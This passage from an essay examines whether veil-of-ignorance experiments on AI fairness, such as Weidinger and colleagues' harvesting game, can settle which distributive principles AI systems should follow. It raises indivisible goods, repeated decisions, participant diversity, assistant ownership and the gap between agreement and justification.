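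The experiments mostly concern income, which suits a guaranteed minimum because it can be divided into small amounts and people can spend it on whatever they need most. AI systems may instead distribute medical care, risk, attention or suspicion. A ventilator cannot be split, so a guaranteed minimum does not help choose between two patients when only one can live. People also apply different standards to different goods. Yaari and Bar-Hillel found that respondents equalized vitamins much more readily than enjoyment of fruit.

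A good rule for a society may also be a poor rule for individual decisions within it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students imagined yearly family incomes, and Rawls meant his principle for society's main institutions. It is disputed whether a private company's AI system is part of those institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one view that includes only bodies with legal power to coerce people, and another on which inclusion depends on how profoundly an institution affects people. Both views would include a bail algorithm, but a shopping assistant may not qualify under either.

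It also matters whether people keep the same position from one decision to the next. Suppose two people hold one field each, and in each round an assistant can add six trees to the dense field or two to the sparse one. If they draw lots for the fields again every round, each person can expect three extra trees a round when the assistant maximizes the total and only one when it helps the sparse field. Over hundreds of rounds, even a cautious person would do better with maximizing. If the fields are permanent, whoever has the sparse one gets nothing from maximizing, however long the game lasts. An AI system that makes millions of small decisions could resemble either case, depending on whether the same people keep losing. In the harvesting experiments, people chose for a single round, so the results cannot show which rule people would want for a system in constant use.

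The participants also differed from the people whom such systems affect. Weidinger and colleagues studied British internet users, each of whom chose alone for a whole group, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had to agree unanimously. Weidinger's team told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they would like to see whether the result holds across more regions and cultures. Almås and colleagues' spectator experiments found large differences between countries, which is a reason to doubt that it will hold everywhere.

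The assistant in the harvesting game also belonged to nobody, so no player had a special claim to its help. But someone who pays for a personal assistant may reasonably expect it to work for them, within limits, rather than help whoever needs it most. Weidinger and colleagues list ownership among the factors that future experiments should vary.

A developer who accepted the floor constraint would still have to set the floor's level, choose a unit of measurement and decide what the machine should do when no available option reaches the floor. A machine cannot follow the rule without these details, and the finding that people chose a floor does not settle them. Human groups disagreed widely about the level of the floor, more than about having one, and the counts of AI groups that chose a floor constraint do not show what level they wanted.

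Agreement is also different from justification, as Deck and colleagues point out when they criticize research that judges a model's ethics by how closely its answers match human opinion. Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments cannot settle which principles AI systems should follow. They value the veil because it is impartial, people of different political views choose alike behind it, and many stand by their choice afterwards. If people's choices are stable, developers also would not have to keep changing the system to match them.

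These arguments support a procedure for choosing principles, so they would support whichever principle people chose by it. The 2023 experiments offered only two principles. If people behind the same veil preferred a floor constraint when it was also offered, a developer who trusted the procedure would have to give up the principle of always helping the most disadvantaged first.
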